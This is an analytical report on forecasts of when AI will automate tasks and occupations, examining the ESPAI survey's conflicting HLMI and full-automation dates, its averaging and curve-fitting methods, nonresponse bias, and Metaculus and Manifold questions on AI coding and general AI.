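The instruction about disruption is the easiest difference to quantify. Respondents asked about HLMI must set aside the possibility of a world war or a collapse in research funding, but those asked about full automation of labor can take it into account, which would push their dates later.

However, a disruption would have to be very likely to explain the gap. The typical fixed-probabilities answer for HLMI reaches 90% after 50 years, but the one for full automation of labor reaches only 50% after 70 years. Suppose respondents regard the two milestones as the same event, and that a major disruption would prevent it altogether. To bring 90% down to 50%, they would have to put the chance of disruption at about 44%, because 90% of the remaining 56% is roughly 50%. If a disruption would only delay automation, they would have to think it even more likely. Some researchers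 may be that pessimistic about the next 70 years, but it's hard to believe that the typical one is. The missing instruction could account for some years of the gap, but probably not for most of it.

### Picturing a hard job

The questions that come before the one about full automation of labor are a more promising explanation. A respondent might name "novelist" as one of the last jobs to become automatable and give it an even chance by 2110. When the next page asks about all occupations, she has to answer 2110 or later to be consistent, and the number she has just typed is an obvious starting point.

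Nobody asks the HLMI group to do anything similar. A respondent who reads "every task" may think of a broad range of office and factory work without looking for the hardest task in it. Other ESPAI answers suggest that many people do this. In the 2023 survey, the date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics was three years later than the date for HLMI, even though HLMI includes that task. If the HLMI group had thought about that problem first, some of them would presumably have given a later date.

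If this explanation is right, the HLMI date is earlier than the one respondents would give after considering the hardest cases. The occupations date may also be too late. Respondents who have just thought about why a novelist is hard to replace may give that one job too much weight, or they may have picked a job that seems hard to automate because of a human element the survey told them to disregard.

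Naming a last job can't explain the whole gap, because part of it appears before people reach that question. The group asked about occupations had already given dates for AI researcher, and its 50% year for that job was later than 2050. The HLMI group's 50% year was 2047, even though HLMI covers all of an AI researcher's tasks. Thinking about truck drivers and surgeons may already have influenced the answers for AI researcher.

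Asking about occupations doesn't always produce late dates either. Respondents expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to become automatable by about 2035, more than a decade before HLMI. The inconsistency appears with the difficult jobs, as one would expect if people asked about tasks in general don't think hard enough about the difficult tasks.

AI Impacts could test this fairly easily by asking a random half of the occupations group about full automation of labor first. If that half gave dates much closer to the HLMI dates, the earlier questions would account for much of the gap. It could also ask some of the HLMI group to name the hardest task they can think of and estimate when machines will be able to do it, before they answer the HLMI question.

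### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Many people find it natural that a whole job would take longer to automate than its individual tasks, and arithmetic supports this view. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and each has a 90% chance of being automatable by 2040, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are automatable by then is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A forecaster could therefore be confident that each task will be automatable by 2040 and still think the whole job probably won't be. Each task would need about a 93% chance for the whole job to have a 50% chance.

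Tasks aren't independent, because the same advance in AI can make many of them feasible at once. If all ten tasks depended on one breakthrough, they would become automatable together, and the chance of automating the whole job would be 90%, the same as for each task. The realistic figure is between 35% and 90%.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect AI to improve at many tasks at the same time. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from O*NET, the US database of occupations. AI was improving across many kinds of work at once, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of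 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, success rates will reach 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

These are rates at which a model produces acceptable work, so they can't replace the 90% in the example, which was the chance that a task becomes automatable at all. But bundling lowers these rates too. If a job requires ten such tasks in a row and failures are independent, all ten would succeed 28% of the time at a success rate of 88%, and 74% of the time at 97%. The work also only has to be of "minimally sufficient quality", whereas ESPAI requires machines to be both better and cheaper than people. A researcher could accept the projection for 2030 and still expect whole occupations to take much longer to automate.

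None of this explains the gap between HLMI and full automation of labor, because HLMI requires machines that can do every task, not just a typical one. In an economy with 50 jobs of ten tasks each, and no task in common, both would require machines that can do all 500 tasks. The chance of reaching either by 2040 would therefore be the same, however closely the tasks are linked.

Bundling could produce a gap only if people asked about HLMI overlook the word "every" and answer about most tasks. The forecast dates give some support for this. Respondents in 2023 expected 33 of the 39 specific tasks to be feasible within ten years. They expected HLMI to take 24 years, so they didn't treat it as just another task, but 24 years is much closer to ten than to the 93 years they expected for full automation of labor.

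### Resistance to automation

The word "occupation" may also make respondents think of employers, licences and trade unions, while "task" does not. A respondent who thinks about surgeons losing their jobs might add decades for hospitals, courts and patients to accept machine surgeons, even though the instructions are to consider only what machines could do.

People writing about the survey have made this mistake. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* explains the gap between the two dates by saying that machines could outperform people at any task without all jobs disappearing immediately. That is true, but the survey's definition of full automation of labor doesn't require any job to disappear. The RAND study by Sarma and colleagues made a similar error when it described the milestone as requiring economic deployment. If writers with the definition in front of them can make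 this mistake, respondents hurrying through a survey probably can too, but this is indirect evidence at best.

The way the answers cluster also fits this explanation. Adamczewski looked at the probabilities people gave for full automation of labor by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The HLMI answers never split so sharply. Perhaps one group was thinking about what machines could do, and the other about what society would allow. But people who interpret the question the same way could still split like this if some think machines will be unable to do a few jobs for centuries and others don't.

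The early dates for truck drivers and retail salespeople count against the idea that respondents routinely added decades for resistance to automation. Trucking has safety regulators, insurers and unions, so under that explanation the date for truck drivers should be late. Respondents may add time only for professions such as surgery, where resistance seems stronger, and the published answers can't rule that out.

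According to its methodology FAQ, AI Impacts tests its questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they think each question means. This should reveal confusing instructions, but it is less likely to reveal when someone understands an instruction and then forgets it while thinking about her own surgeon.

### Inconsistent answers

Many respondents may have no settled opinion about a date so far away. If so, they make up an answer when they see the question, and a small change in what they were just thinking about can change that answer a lot. AI Impacts lists inconsistency across different forms of a question among the survey's most serious limitations in its FAQ. It keeps the different forms in every wave partly so that the inconsistency remains visible.

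The round numbers in the raw answers also suggest that respondents had only a vague idea of when all labor would be automated. The median waits for full automation of labor were 40, 70 and 100 years in the 2023 survey. In 2016, Grace and colleagues got 50, 100 and 200 years. People who had worked through the remaining obstacles might occasionally say 85 years instead of "about a century".

The explanation from unstable opinions is largely compatible with the others. It accounts for why respondents are so easy to influence, but not for why occupations get the later date every time. Something else has to push the answers in one direction, and the questions about hard jobs are the best candidate, though resistance to automation may also contribute.

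Another part of the survey gives some support to an early date for much of AI's work, but little evidence about the hardest jobs. AI Impacts asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation of labor. But full automation can't happen until the slowest area gets there, and the median doesn't show how long that would take.

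AI Impacts could test whether researchers would stand by both dates by asking some of them both questions and then pointing out the conflict. If most of them moved their occupations date earlier, the HLMI date would be the better guide to their considered view. If they instead made their HLMI date fifty years later, many articles that cite the HLMI date would need correcting.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

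Wording also affects the answers within each of the two questions. Dates differ between the half of respondents who name years for set probabilities (fixed-probabilities) and the half who give probabilities for set years (fixed-years), even though both formats describe the same curve and should produce roughly the same dates.

Forecasts depend partly on how the question is asked. In 2023, people who were given probabilities and asked to name years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2040, while people who were given years and asked for probabilities put it at 2057. Grace and colleagues found that the second format, called fixed-years, also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing within a single definition at 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year difference in 2023.

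The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. If AI Impacts had used only one form of the question, the date would have been seven years earlier or ten years later, even with the same population of researchers and definition of HLMI.

The main text of Grace and colleagues' paper doesn't give this comparison for AI researchers, but AI Impacts has published the anonymous answers, so readers could calculate it. Adamczewski shows the effect for retail salespeople. Half of the people asked about 2043 gave the job at least a 50% chance of being automatable by then. Among those asked to name the year with a 50% chance, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. If the wording also doubles the expected wait for AI researchers, it would move that date by more years than it moves the HLMI date, because the wait is longer to begin with.

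For full automation of labor, the effect looks smaller in the raw medians, at least for low probabilities. The median respondent asked for years gave a 10% chance after 40 years, and the median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 10% chance within 50 years, a difference of about ten years.

It isn't clear why the wording matters. Perhaps asking for the year by which a milestone has a 90% chance of arriving encourages people to assume it will arrive fairly soon, since the alternative is to enter a date centuries away or "never". When asked for the chance that it will arrive within ten years, a doubter can enter 0%. This is a guess, and it gives no reason to trust one wording over the other.

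The effect of question form can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, since AI Impacts uses both forms for both milestones and the gap is large in each. It does widen the survey's full range. A writer could correctly attribute either 2040 (the fixed-probabilities answers on HLMI) or 2116 (the combined answers on full automation of labor) to AI researchers surveyed in October 2023.

Wording can have much larger effects on other subjects. AI Impacts' FAQ describes a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which people saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and then gave the risk of human extinction as "1 in X". Their probabilities were nearly a million times lower than answers to an ordinary question. AI Impacts knows of only one such result and doubts that it would hold up widely, so it is not good evidence that forecasts of automation are equally sensitive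 to wording.

### Which date gets quoted

Adamczewski checked how other writers use the 2023 results by going through the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or full automation of labor, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The split is lopsided, though the sample is tiny and Google Scholar's ordering isn't random.

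News coverage often does the same thing in a milder form. VentureBeat's headline reported a 50% chance of AI beating humans at all tasks within 20 years, while full automation of labor appeared only in the body of the article. Vive USA also led with the 2047 date for all tasks and gave the 2116 date for full automation further down. Readers who stop at the headline will think researchers expect machines to overtake people at everything by mid-century, and won't learn that another random group from the same survey put the equivalent milestone 69 years later.

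HLMI may get more attention without anyone meaning to mislead. More people answered that question, "every task" is easy to explain, and a date within the reader's lifetime makes a better story than one in the next century. But someone who wanted to play down the prospect of automation could just as easily quote only the 2116 date, which would also be accurate.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one question and combines the answers, giving each version equal weight. He thinks it's futile to publish a separate date for each and hope that writers will repeat both. His preferred method of averaging gives a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations will be automatable by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He would rather people quote the 20% and 80% dates than the 50% date, so that readers can see how uncertain the forecast is.

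The drawback is that the combined date, 2073, doesn't represent what either group said. If the HLMI group gave early dates because it forgot about difficult jobs, combining its answers with the others only halves the mistake. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already combines fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, so anyone who objects to combining in principle should object to that too. This reply is good but incomplete, because the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions are unmistakably about the same event, whereas people asked about tasks and people asked about occupations may have had different events in mind. Giving both dates, with a sentence on how little the definitions differ, takes slightly more space but shows the disagreement.

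The choice of question affects what readers conclude about programming and AI research. Both kinds of work consist of tasks, so a respondent who gives HLMI an even chance by 2042 must also accept at least an even chance that machines could do all of that work by then. A writer who quotes only the forecast for full automation of labor would give 2098 as the latest date for that even chance.

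## How do thousands of separate answers become one headline year?

AI Impacts calculates the 50% years that ESPAI is best known for, such as 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2023 wave. It turns each person's answers into a curve, averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. Different choices at each step would give a different year, and so might a different set of respondents.

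### Fitting a curve to each person

Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. To average two people's answers, the analysts need a probability from each person for every year, including years that neither mentioned.

Grace and colleagues get these probabilities by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. Its cumulative curve starts at zero on the date of the survey and climbs smoothly towards 100%. Two numbers determine the curve, one setting its shape and the other stretching it along the time axis. The fitting program searches for the pair that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three answers.

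A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two answers exactly, but usually not three. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, cutting the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in several thousand. This happened because the fitting program weights a miss of ten percentage points the same near 100% as near 50%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

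A gamma curve must also reach 100% eventually. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never do a job, no gamma curve can represent her view, however well it matches her three answers.

The bad fits have little effect on the average. Adamczewski tried a measure of error that penalises misses near 0% and 100% more heavily, other standard curves, and his own "flexible" curves, which pass through all three answers. None of these changes moved the average much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. The flexible curves are proprietary, but he has published the fitted results, and the standard curves support the same conclusion.

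### Averaging the curves

The published forecast is the mean of the individual curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Here t is a year and n is the number of respondents. F₁(t) through Fₙ(t) are the probabilities, one from each respondent's fitted curve, that the milestone has arrived by year t. F(t) is their average, and the 50% year is the year in which F(t) equals 0.5.

Suppose three respondents, Cara, Dan and Eve, give a milestone an 80%, 50% and 5% chance of being reached by 2045. The table also shows the chances their curves give for three other years.

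| By the end of | Cara | Dan | Eve | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 11% | 0% | 17% | 11% |
| 2045 | 80% | 50% | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| 2050 | 85% | 57% | 8% | 50% | 57% |
| 2080 | 98% | 90% | 22% | 70% | 90% |

The mean for 2045 is 45%, so the milestone's 50% year comes later, in 2050. The median for 2045 is Dan's 50%, so using the median makes 2045 the 50% year. If Eve changed her 5% to 45%, the mean would rise to 58%, but the median would stay at 50% because it depends only on the middle answer, which would still be Dan's.

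In the table, the median is also lower than the mean in the early years and higher in the later ones. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, full automation of labor and all four named jobs. A few confident people like Cara raise the mean early on, and a few doubters like Eve keep it down for decades. The median forecast is therefore concentrated in fewer years.

Some forecasting researchers recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds. Cara's 80% is odds of 4 to 1, Dan's 50% is 1 to 1 and Eve's 5% is 1 to 19. Multiplying the three and taking the cube root gives odds of about 0.6 to 1, or 37%. This method gives more weight to extreme answers, which makes sense if Eve has good reasons for saying 5% and not 20%. But a single answer of 0% makes the group's result 0%, and many ESPAI curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in any given year.

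Adamczewski had to cap the extreme answers to use the method, and the result depends heavily on where the caps are. The ordinary mean behaves roughly like this method with answers below 10% raised to 10% and answers above 90% lowered to 90%. He thinks capping at those levels throws away a lot of information, especially since half of the respondents were explicitly asked for their 10% and 90% years.

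Averaging the years instead of the probabilities works even worse, because a few answers of "never" can decide the result. In 2023, the mean estimate of the time until a 50% chance of full automation of labor was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

Adamczewski eventually chose the median, mainly because it gives the same result whether he takes it across years or across probabilities. He says his confidence that this improves on the published method is "very low".

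### How far the choices move the date

The first two rows below come from Adamczewski's rerun of the published method on the 2023 answers. That rerun gives 2110 for full automation of labor, six years before the published 2116. The third row comes from his preferred method, which also pools the two milestones.

| Milestone and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
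| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both milestones, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling the milestones accounts for nearly all of the 26 years between 2047 and 2073. When Adamczewski applied the median and the flexible curves to each milestone separately, the 50% years stayed very close to the published ones. The median mostly affects the ends of the forecast. His pooled 80% date is earlier than the 80% date for either milestone under the published method, which could not happen if he had pooled the answers and still taken the mean.

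The pooled date also depends on how the two groups are weighted. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI, so pooling all the answers without adjustment would have given theirs 69% of the weight and presumably produced an earlier date. Adamczewski resampled the smaller group to make the weights equal. This is reasonable if neither question is better than the other, but the answers don't determine which weights to use.

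AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave a headline forecast of 37 years until HLMI, but acknowledged that this was "biasedly not including" the answers on full automation of labor. Those answers had been much later in the 2016 survey.

The respondents disagree widely, which these dates don't show. For the pooled milestone, a quarter of Adamczewski's curves are below 1% in 2048 and another quarter are above 60%. By 2103, the middle half of the curves ranges from 25% to 100%. He shades this range on his chart, and of his changes, this is the one he is most confident about.

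The charts by Grace and colleagues also have a shaded band, but theirs is a 95% confidence interval for the average. It shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and it narrows as more people answer, even if they disagree just as much. Grace and colleagues warn that the thinner band in 2023 comes from the larger sample and doesn't mean that opinions converged. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

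The disagreement makes averages especially hard to interpret for full automation of labor, because the answers for late years cluster near 0% and near 100%. An average of 50% then means roughly that half of the people are almost sure machines will be able to do every job by that year and the other half are almost sure they won't, with hardly anyone putting the chance near 50%.

### Dates after 2100

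The fixed-years questions about occupations reach only 50 years ahead, to 2073 in the 2023 wave, so half of the respondents gave no probability for any later year. Their contribution to the published date of 2116 comes from curves that extend 43 years past their last answer.

The median answers in that half were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Several standard curves pass exactly through the last two answers and come within one percentage point of the first, but they give very different dates.

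| Curve | Chance of full automation of labor by 2116 | 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 28% | 2165 |
| Gamma | 26% | 2182 |
| Lognormal | 22% | 2252 |

A person with these answers could have a 50% year of 2165 or 2252, depending only on which curve the analyst chooses. The chance she gives to 2116 or earlier varies much less, from 22% to 28%. The published method averages the chances rather than the 50% years, which helps explain why Adamczewski found that changing the curve made little difference to the group's date.

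That is only partly reassuring, because all three curves rise smoothly after 2073, and her probability might not. If she said 10% because she thinks machines will either manage it soon or never, her actual probability for 2116 might be 12%. Her survey answers don't show whether she thinks this or expects steady progress.

The other half of the respondents provide firmer evidence because they named years themselves. Their median answers were 70 years for a 50% chance (2093) and 100 years for a 90% chance (2123), so for many of them 2116 lies between two years they gave.

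Small errors in the average curve also shift late dates more than early ones, because the curve flattens out. In Adamczewski's rerun, the chance of full automation of labor rises from 20% to 50% in 59 years, or about two years per percentage point. The next 30 points take 733 years, or about 24 years each. If the assumed curves made the average a few points too high around 2116, the 50% year could move by anywhere from one decade to several. The HLMI date is much more reliable, because 2047 falls well within the 40 years that the fixed-years questions cover.

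### The people behind the average

The calculation can only represent the people who answer. Portfolio reports a response rate of 10% for the December 2024 wave, compared with 15% in 2023. Nearly a quarter of the 2024 responses came from people AI Impacts had invited by mistake, and it left those out of the analysis.

Removing people who should not have been invited is sensible and needn't bias the dates. But it seems slightly inconsistent with AI Impacts' FAQ, which lists the apparent exclusion of 20% of completed responses as a weakness of another survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues.

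With response rates this low, the survey average could be heavily biased. Suppose that 15% of the people contacted answered, and that they gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047. If everyone else would have said 0%, the average for the whole group would be 7.5%. If everyone else would have said 100%, it would be 92.5%. Nobody expects either extreme, but trusting the published date requires evidence that nonrespondents think much like respondents.

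Some of that evidence comes from the 2023 wave, for which AI Impacts looked up details of many people who hadn't responded. Grace and colleagues conclude that most groups took part at similar rates. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia mattered more for the dates. They were 84% as likely as average to respond and expected HLMI sooner than others did, so a balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

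The lower response rate among people who studied in Asia probably has only a small effect. Suppose they made up half of the people contacted and gave HLMI a 60% chance by 2047, while the rest gave it 40%. They would then make up 42% of the respondents, and the survey average would be 48.4% instead of the true 50%. Judging by how steeply Adamczewski's average for HLMI rises around 2047, that would make the 50% year one to three years later.

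A bias based on opinion is harder to measure, because nobody can look up what researchers who didn't respond think. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly objected that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about AI's risks, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently. The objection also applies to dates, because a researcher who thinks talk of human-level AI is hype has little reason to spend 15 minutes estimating when it will arrive.

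AI Impacts replies first that its response rate is normal. It cites Hamilton (2003), which found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the survey was carelessly run, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample.

The second reply is that the invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people can't easily decide whether to take part based on their views about risk. The reply is weaker for views about dates, since the phrase makes it fairly obvious that the survey will ask for them.

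AI Impacts' best evidence against bias in the risk estimates is that respondents who had barely thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as everyone else. The FAQ doesn't make the same comparison for dates, although the published answers should make it possible.

AI Impacts also ran what it calls a tiny informal poll, which suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents don't respond for reasons related to their opinions. It doubts the share is that high. But if it is, and those people would have given HLMI only a 10% chance by 2047, including them would lower the average from 50% to about 47% and delay the 50% year by roughly two to seven years. That shift would matter, but it is much smaller than the 69-year gap between the HLMI and full automation dates.

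People who quit the survey partway can't bias the result much either. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the final page. Even if all of the other 5% would have given HLMI no chance by 2047, the average would fall by only 2.5 percentage points.

The 2023 checks can't measure the gap left by work that never appears at the surveyed venues. According to Portfolio, this gap probably leaves researchers at frontier AI companies under-represented in the December 2024 wave.

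### Expertise in AI and skill at forecasting

Even a perfectly representative sample would only show what AI researchers believe, and those beliefs may be wrong. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and add that they may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical influences on AI.

Working in the field helps with part of the question. Someone who trains models every day knows which problems have recently become easy and which published results don't hold up outside the original test, so she should be better than an outsider at judging whether current methods are close to replicating a paper.

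The date when machines will do every job depends on how much companies invest, how many chips they can buy and whether governments intervene, and researchers may know no more about these than any attentive newspaper reader. They also get little practice at long-range forecasting, because they learn within days whether an experiment worked but will have retired before anyone can check a forecast for 2070.

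In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America, even though both groups publish at the same conferences and read the same papers. Something other than the state of the technology must be influencing the forecasts of at least one group, perhaps general attitudes to progress or a different reading of the question.

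AI Impacts accepts that most individual answers can't be very accurate, because they are too far apart. It points out that the average could still be good if some people guessed too early and others too late, so that their errors cancelled out. Averaging doesn't remove an error that most people share, such as forgetting the hardest tasks when they read "every task", even if the survey includes another thousand researchers.

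Some critics say that even experts have no valid technical basis for such predictions. AI Impacts replies that governments and companies already act on guesses about AI's future, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. It wants readers to treat the figures as rough estimates, and says it would prefer trustworthy quantitative models where they exist.

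The models available so far also give very different dates. Grace and colleagues cite a review of attempts to calculate when AI will reach human level or transform society. An approach based on comparisons with biological brains gave a 50% year of 2052, one based on simulating a whole brain gave 2064, two others gave dates after 2100, and one that tried to count the remaining insights gave a date after 3000.

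## What do Metaculus and other open forecasting platforms predict?

On 26 October 2026, Metaculus users gave the "first general AI system" an even chance of arriving by 8 November 2030. That is about twelve years earlier than the date AI researchers gave in December 2024 for HLMI. The system has to assemble a model car as well as pass a programming test, so the date is weak evidence about programming alone. Questions more directly about automated coding or AI research have forecast dates between 2027 and 2033, mostly from far fewer people. The median forecast is that the US will have about 11% fewer software developers in 2035 than in 2025.

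### How a Metaculus question works

Metaculus forecasters enter a probability for a yes-or-no question and draw a probability curve over the possible dates for a question about when something will happen. They can change their forecasts at any time and explain their reasoning in the comments.

According to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. For example, if three people forecast 20% a year ago and two forecast 60% this week, the ordinary median is 20%. If each recent forecast counts double, the two 60% forecasts make up four-sevenths of the total weight, and the median becomes 60%.

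The weighting keeps the community prediction current even when many users have stopped updating their forecasts. But a total such as 1,900 forecasters can overstate how many people today's prediction reflects, because forecasts last updated years ago get little weight.

For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster's "baseline" score is:

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% always scores zero. Forecasters get the highest expected score by entering the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes an event is 70% likely and enters 70% gets about 49 points if it happens and loses about 74 if it doesn't, for an expected gain of 12. If she enters 95% instead, she gets 93 points if it happens but loses 332 if it doesn't, for an expected loss of 35.

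On questions that ask for a date, a forecaster's score depends on how much probability she placed near the actual date, compared with a forecast spread evenly over the whole range. A separate "peer" score compares her with the other forecasters. Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open, which rewards people for being right early.

In Metaculus' *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016), 170 forecasters gave a median date of 16 November 2026, with the middle half of their probability between March 2023 and July 2032. The question resolved as 7 July 2021, more than five years before the median. The community still got a positive baseline score, 9.3, because it had put slightly more weight on 2021 than a flat distribution would have. Forecasting had closed at the start of 2020, so nobody could update in the 18 months before the resolution date.

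### How prediction markets differ

On Kalshi and Polymarket, people bet real money by buying and selling shares in an outcome. Manifold works similarly, but mostly with play money. Forecasters on Metaculus don't bet anything.

If a share pays $1 when an event happens and costs 30 cents, the price implies a 30% chance of the event. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% can expect to make 10 cents per share, and her buying pushes the price up. She can buy more shares if she is confident, whereas on Metaculus she would still have only one forecast. She can also sell at a profit once other traders agree with her, which may be years before the event.

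Prices are less informative when the event is far in the future, because buying a share ties up money. Suppose a market will pay out in nine years and a trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar in nine years is worth about 64 cents to her today. If she thinks the event is 80% likely, a "yes" share is worth 52 cents to her and a "no" share 13 cents. At any price between 52 and 87 cents for "yes", she has no reason to hold either share until the end, so the price could stay well away from 80 cents without her correcting it. Platforms can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money.

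Any Manifold user can open a market, and the person who opens it normally decides how it resolves. That makes it easy to ask about milestones that are hard to define, but traders have to guess how one person will judge the result. The creator of a market on whether AI can do a senior machine learning engineer's technical work warns in its description that it will "resolve somewhat subjectively".

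### Questions about coding and AI research

The largest of these questions, from Metaculus' collection *Forecasting AI Futures*, is when AIs will "program programs that can program AIs". The smaller ones include three from Manifold: *When will an AI be able to write an OS from scratch*, *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* and *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles*. None of these four had resolved by the reading date in the table.

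| Milestone | What has to happen | Forecasters | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs that program programs that can program AIs (Metaculus) | On request, an AI could build a programming system that can itself write a speech-transcribing AI from scratch | 627 | 24 April 2028 (October 2025) |
| Operating system from scratch (Manifold) | In under a day and without human help, an AI writes an operating system at least as good as Windows 95 in its basic services | 16 | 2033 (October 2025) |
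| "High" self-improvement risk (Manifold) | OpenAI reports that one of its models has reached this level of its own risk framework | 3 | Passes 50% in 2028 (December 2025) |
| Three self-improvement cycles (Manifold) | An AI improves itself three times in a row without human intervention, gaining at least 5% on a benchmark each time | 2 | 50% before December 2029 (March 2026) |

The Metaculus question is the only one of the four with a sizeable crowd, but its wording is so loose that it could resolve without any AI having found a better way to build AI, which is what would matter for an intelligence explosion. The AI must be able to build a programming system that can write a speech-transcription system "from scratch". A modern coding model could already write such a system by downloading public speech recordings, picking a standard network design and writing a short training script. With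 enough computing power, it could also train a standard coding model to do the same, which would meet the literal condition. The resulting transcription system might be worse than those already available for free.

Some Metaculus users have argued in the comments that machines already meet the condition. Others could reasonably take "from scratch" to mean that the AI must invent the network design, which is much closer to research. The date of 24 April 2028 probably reflects forecasts based on both readings, along with guesses about which one Metaculus will accept.

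Metaculus has a more recent forecast for what appears to be the same question under a shorter title. In June 2026, it showed a date of 10 April 2027, on the condition that the US did not restrict computing power before 2026. That condition was met, so the forecast still applies, but only 12 people contributed to it. The one-year difference from the larger crowd's date is therefore not good evidence that opinion changed.

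The market on self-improvement cycles is stricter in some ways, since the AI has to decide for itself what kind of change to make and someone independent has to verify the gains. But three gains of 5% could take a benchmark score from 40 to only about 46, perhaps through modest adjustments to how the model runs. In March 2026, the market gave a 50% chance before December 2029 and the same chance before December 2030, which implies no chance of reaching the milestone in the year between. Nobody is likely to believe that, but the market had only two traders, and no one had traded to correct the prices.

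Two other markets cover something closer to a whole job. Manifold's *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?* requires an AI that can do everything a current AI researcher does, including proposing ideas, reviewing code and brainstorming with coworkers. The AI only has to do this in one area of AI research, such as interpretability (the study of how models work internally), so the market could resolve while people still did most AI research. The Manifold market on senior machine learning engineers covers only the technical part of the job as it was in 2024. Its creator says it can resolve even if all the engineers stay employed doing something slightly different, so the market is about whether AI can do the work.

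None of these questions uses the "superhuman coder" milestone, which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) made well known. AI 2027 is a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and *Timelines Forecast* is one of its supporting forecasts. It defines a superhuman coder as a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply, and it predicts when the company will develop one internally. A platform would find it hard to judge whether this had happened, because the company could keep the system secret for months and outsiders can't easily compare it with the company's best engineer.

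Platforms also ask about coding tests because their results are much easier to judge. In March 2025, the median forecast from 139 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) was 2027.

### The "first general AI system" question

Many more people have answered Metaculus's question about general AI, and its criteria do include a programming test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the Metaculus question, reproduces the criteria in full. A single system has to do all of the following:

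- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions across many subjects, with no subject below 75%
- solve at least 90% of the "interview-level" problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with its first answer to each

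The last item is a narrow test of programming, because interview problems are short and self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. A working programmer also has to find out what customers want and change old code without breaking it. Models that write most of a company's code may already be able to pass this item. If so, the question remains open because of the other three.

The 50% date for the full list can't be earlier than the 50% date for its hardest item. For example, suppose the probabilities by the end of 2028 were 99% for programming, 97% for the exam questions, 75% for the Turing test and 45% for the model car. The chance that one system had done all four by then couldn't exceed 45%, so the 50% date for the full list would fall after 2028.

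If Metaculus had left out the model Ferrari, its 50% date for "general AI" would be earlier, perhaps by years, even with no change in forecasts about programming. The chances of failing the other three items are 1%, 3% and 25%, which add up to 29%. The chance of passing all three is therefore at least 71%, however the items are related, which puts the 50% date before the end of 2028.

The question can also resolve without a full demonstration, so a system could count before anyone has seen it build the car. It can resolve on a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or on a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

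The resolution date is the day the developers first describe the system publicly, even if the judgement comes later, so forecasters have to consider systems that already exist. On 26 October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus's companion question about a "weakly general" system put a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September 2026. The most natural explanation is that they saw a fair chance that some system had already qualified and that Metaculus would later say so, which means they were partly predicting how Metaculus would judge the question.

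The companion question's median was 3 September 2027. The full "general AI" question had a median of November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. In June, Metaculus had shown a median of February 2033 for that question.

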